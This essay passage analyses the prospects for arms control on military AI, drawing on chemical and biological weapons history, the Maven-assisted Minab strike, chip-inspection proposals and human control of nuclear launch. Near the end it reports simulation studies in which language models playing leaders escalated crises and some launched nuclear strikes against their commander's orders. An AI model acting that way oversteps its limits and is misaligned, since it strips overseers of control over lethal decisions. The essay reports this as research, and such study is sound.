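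These accounts are compatible. An outdated record could have led to the same strike in any war, but Maven had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice a mistake. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether a slower review would have caught this one. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

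After the Minab strike, the command responsible for the war tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The American military thus took the strike as a reason to use more AI, whereas the 1968 nerve gas accident in Utah gave critics of chemical weapons their best argument for getting rid of them.

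That response has some merit. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images of the site showed new walls and a separate entrance, changes of a kind that software can detect. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) concludes that analysts must learn when to question AI, not that armies should stop using it. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so they don't get them.

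### Substitutes and revulsion

Britain, France and the United States stopped making biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, which threatened an enemy's cities more reliably. Armies have no such alternative to AI. Without Maven, the Pentagon would need many more analysts and would still be slower. The closest substitute is in Ukraine, where both sides fly some drones on long fiber-optic cables that can't be jammed. The cables limit a drone's range and sometimes snag, but they let a pilot keep control until impact. Where the cables work, an army would lose less by giving up drones that finish an attack on their own.

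The Pentagon does have a choice of suppliers, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. In June the Trump administration disclosed in a federal lawsuit that it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). Competition between AI companies helps a government replace a company that objects, but it doesn't help the government do without AI.

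Military AI also provokes less public revulsion than chemical and biological weapons. States hid their biological weapons because they expected condemnation, but the Pentagon advertises its AI. Its chief AI officer explained Maven to a Palantir conference less than two weeks into the war and called it "revolutionary". Doctors can often recognize gas injuries, whereas a missile aimed with AI's help looks like any other missile. The Minab strike caused outrage because American missiles had killed children, and the UN mission could call it a likely war crime without determining what the software did.

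Machines that choose and attack people by themselves provoke a much stronger reaction, judging by the 163 votes for negotiations in October 2026. The history of chemical and biological weapons applies best to this part of military AI.

### Why civilian AI makes military AI hard to limit

Germs and toxic chemicals also have civilian uses, so dual use alone does not make arms control impossible. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe, divides the problem into two parts. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. That depends on whether the two look different, develop along different paths and turn up in different places, and whether converting one to the other takes a long time. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

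If a weapon resembles a civilian product, inspectors have to go inside facilities because satellites are not enough to tell the two apart. Those inspectors learn about much more than the weapon they came to check if armies use the technology everywhere. States can usually cope with either difficulty alone. A uranium enrichment plant looks much the same whether it serves power stations or bombs, but it stands apart from the rest of the armed forces, so inspectors learn few other secrets. Navies use warships for many purposes, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, so rivals could enforce the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s by watching from outside.

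If a technology has both problems, a treaty needs inspections that no government will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for cooperation, and their main example is anti-satellite weapons. In 1967, when the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, each could still tell what the other's satellites were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. American officials thought a ban would need inspections but feared what inspectors would learn about the satellites their forces depended on. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

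A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers could not agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets. By the 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, and the two sides limited them without inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be firmly in the dead zone, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may exist only in the code, and armed forces will use AI in almost everything they do. They call the challenges of controlling it "insurmountable". The Grok lawsuit fits their argument. The administration mentioned the strikes while defending one of Musk's data centers, and an inspector looking for military AI would have to enter commercial sites like that one.

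The theory describes AI well, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "insurmountable" implies. Only five of the 29 cases in the data are in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, which no government seems to have seriously tried to limit. Another is biotechnology since 1953, which is covered by the BWC. Vaynman and Volpe give biotechnology and chemical technology the same scores (hard to distinguish, rare in armies and common in industry), yet they put chemical technology in an easier category. Their scores therefore cannot explain why the CWC has inspectors and the BWC has none. The history suggests that timing and the choices of American and Soviet leaders mattered more.

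One recommendation for technologies in the dead zone is to restrict how states use them, not which capabilities they have, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas. Other states can then respond only after a violation has done its damage. With AI, they might not know that a violation had occurred, as the dispute over Minab suggests.

### Counting chips

The most developed proposals for verifying compliance with limits on AI rely on its hardware. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, and data centers are much easier to find than code. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that these chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody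 could secretly assemble a large cluster.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares this kind of scheme with nuclear inspections and is cautiously optimistic. Countries would have to disclose where their data centers are, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did with their nuclear weapons bases. By a rough calculation, the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states already accept for nuclear energy. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but earlier versions concentrated on the sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, including in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb. Baker concludes that states should set up a limited system early and expand it when they have the political will, after researchers have found ways to inspect chips without exposing the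 owners' secrets.

Chip inspections would verify how developers train very large models, but not what armies do with them. A company can train a model for civilian customers and later sell it to the military. The software that guides a small drone may also need too little computing power for inspectors to notice.

Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI researchers to lead arms control research, suggest limiting computing power only in military systems. They hope this would spare civilian industry. They also suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. Inspectors would also have to separate military from civilian computing, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe consider unsolvable.

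They also want researchers to define which capabilities a treaty should prohibit, build tools to detect them, study how rival states' AI systems could cooperate, and measure when people are losing control of military decisions. They argue that the BWC never got inspections because so many companies and governments were involved, the ability to do the research had spread around the world, and most of that research was dual-use. They expect these problems to be worse for AI, and they note that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a good reason to want arms control, but it doesn't show that states will agree to it.

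The case for developing AI inspection methods before governments agree to use them rests mostly on nuclear history, but the chemical weapons record supports it better. Finland's chemists started work on detection methods long before the superpowers agreed to inspections, so the methods were available once the leaders changed their minds. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a review of five security arrangements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect governments to accept more intrusive checks on AI the more dangerous they think it is. A frightening accident could quickly change how dangerous AI seems, and governments could then start inspections sooner if someone had already worked out how to inspect a data center.

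### Do states simply adopt whatever works?

If Cross and Carus's argument about usefulness also holds for AI, governments will adopt any military AI that works and agree to ban only systems that don't. Fujimoto and Benz also see pressure to adopt, since a commander who turns down a faster system may look irresponsible.

The chemical and biological record may be too narrow to show whether states will limit weapons they badly want, because it includes so few of them. Governments have limited other weapons they valued highly, including battleships, long-range missiles and combat aircraft. In those agreements, rivals accepted mutual limits that they could check, and in most cases they kept some of the weapons. So states can agree to limit useful weapons, but the limits usually come from bargaining between rivals and are seldom complete bans. For most military AI, rivals lack a way to check that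 limits are being followed.

### Do AI staff have more leverage than biologists had?

Most biological weapons programs could fill their few posts from a whole profession. By contrast, a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they compete fiercely for a small number of leading researchers. These researchers can find equally good civilian jobs, and they know much more about what their employers sell than a junior Soviet virologist knew about Biopreparat. These differences give some reason to expect refusal by AI staff to have more effect than refusal by biologists. If the staff of every leading company refused the same work at once, the Pentagon would struggle to replace them.

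So far AI companies have never all refused military work at the same time, and the Pentagon has needed only one willing company. Defense contractors such as Palantir also recruit people who want to do military work. Some refusals come too late to matter, because anyone can keep using a model after its developer has published it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama, which Meta had released under terms forbidding military use. AI staff probably have more leverage than biologists had, but only over the newest models and while their companies keep those models to themselves.

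### Researchers in China and Russia

The Llama case also raises the question of whether a norm among researchers can restrain both sides. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread what the authorities consider false information about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. Thousands of Russian scientists had just signed an open letter against the invasion of Ukraine. China does not tolerate independent campaigns against its defense policy, and a 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist its intelligence services. Researchers in either country may privately dislike military AI, but they can't organize a public refusal like the one at Google.

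A norm that depends on open refusal would therefore mostly restrain democracies, and their governments would worry about falling behind. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same because American nuclear weapons made up for anything the Soviets might gain. An American president who unilaterally gave up AI targeting would have no similar protection.

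Scientists in closed states can still advise their governments. With official permission, Soviet scientists discussed missile defense with American colleagues before the 1972 treaty that limited it. Since 2023, senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, mainly to discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI rather than weapons. Advice through such channels works best when it appeals to a government's own interests. It can help governments reach an agreement, but it can't replace one. Scientists who have influence with the leadership may also ask for more weapons, as Ovchinnikov did.

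### A ban on all military AI

Judging by the chemical and biological record, a complete ban on military AI would fail, and this prediction is about as safe as any in this field. The ban would cover translation, maintenance schedules and the sorting of satellite images, none of which the public detests. Very few AI researchers strongly object to military logistics, so the profession would not support the ban. Inspectors would need access to ordinary offices and data centers, and an army that cheated could disguise its systems as civilian software. The closest precedent in Vaynman and Volpe's data is the motor vehicle, which every army uses and no treaty limits.

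Governments might agree to exchange information instead. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, a Cold War practice in which rivals tell one another more about their forces without promising to reduce them. That could prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not restrict how armies use AI.

### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has far better prospects. It would cover the use of AI that people find most disturbing, the Red Cross supports it, and armies could still use autonomy against missiles, aircraft and vehicles. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 under roughly the same conditions.

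Soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, and a drone that can recognize a truck may need only a software update to recognize a person. An inspector who examined the drone could not say what it would do after a later update. Survivors of an attack would also struggle to prove that no human had chosen them as targets, unless someone recovered the drone and could read its software.

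The most likely result is a treaty that most states join but the main military powers do not, like the one on landmines. Because the CCW's 2026 conference left every member with a veto, supporters would probably have to negotiate the treaty outside the CCW. It might still embarrass some governments that stayed out and make companies reluctant to sell the weapons openly. Members that came to fear an invasion would be tempted to leave, as Russia's neighbors left the landmine treaty. If fiber-optic cables or better radios keep human pilots effective, states would give up less by joining, and the ban would be more likely to last.

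Researchers could strengthen the case for a ban by showing how often AI weapons mistake civilians for soldiers. Officers might listen, since a weapon that attacks the wrong people is also less useful to them. But the same research could lead engineers to fix the errors, which would remove one of the practical arguments for a ban.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A promise that only people will decide to launch nuclear weapons fits the record best, because leaders would give up almost nothing they want. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike does not need to retaliate within minutes, and few leaders would willingly hand that decision to anyone else. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, reportedly left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

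Each side also benefits from the other's restraint. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a government may want its enemies to keep humans in charge because the alternative is worse, even if it doesn't trust those humans. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear attack. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their commander's orders. These simulations did not test real command systems, but an adviser could still show a president the results as a concrete example.

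Some governments have already committed to keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised this in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement. Nobody can verify these promises, since no nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command system. But cheating would bring most states little advantage, so the lack of inspections matters less than it did for the Biological Weapons Convention. The most likely exception is a country that fears losing its small arsenal in a surprise attack, because it might see automatic retaliation as useful.

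Scientists could help leaders, as Meselson did in 1969, to make a promise clearer and firmer when they are already inclined to make it. It would be harder to extend the promise to the systems that inform the decision. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm. A commander who relies on AI to interpret such warnings could make the final decision and still simply accept the machine's interpretation, as some of the officers who used Maven reportedly did. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces with the help of AI includes nuclear command and communications. Armed forces value faster warning, so they are likely to resist limits on AI in warning systems.
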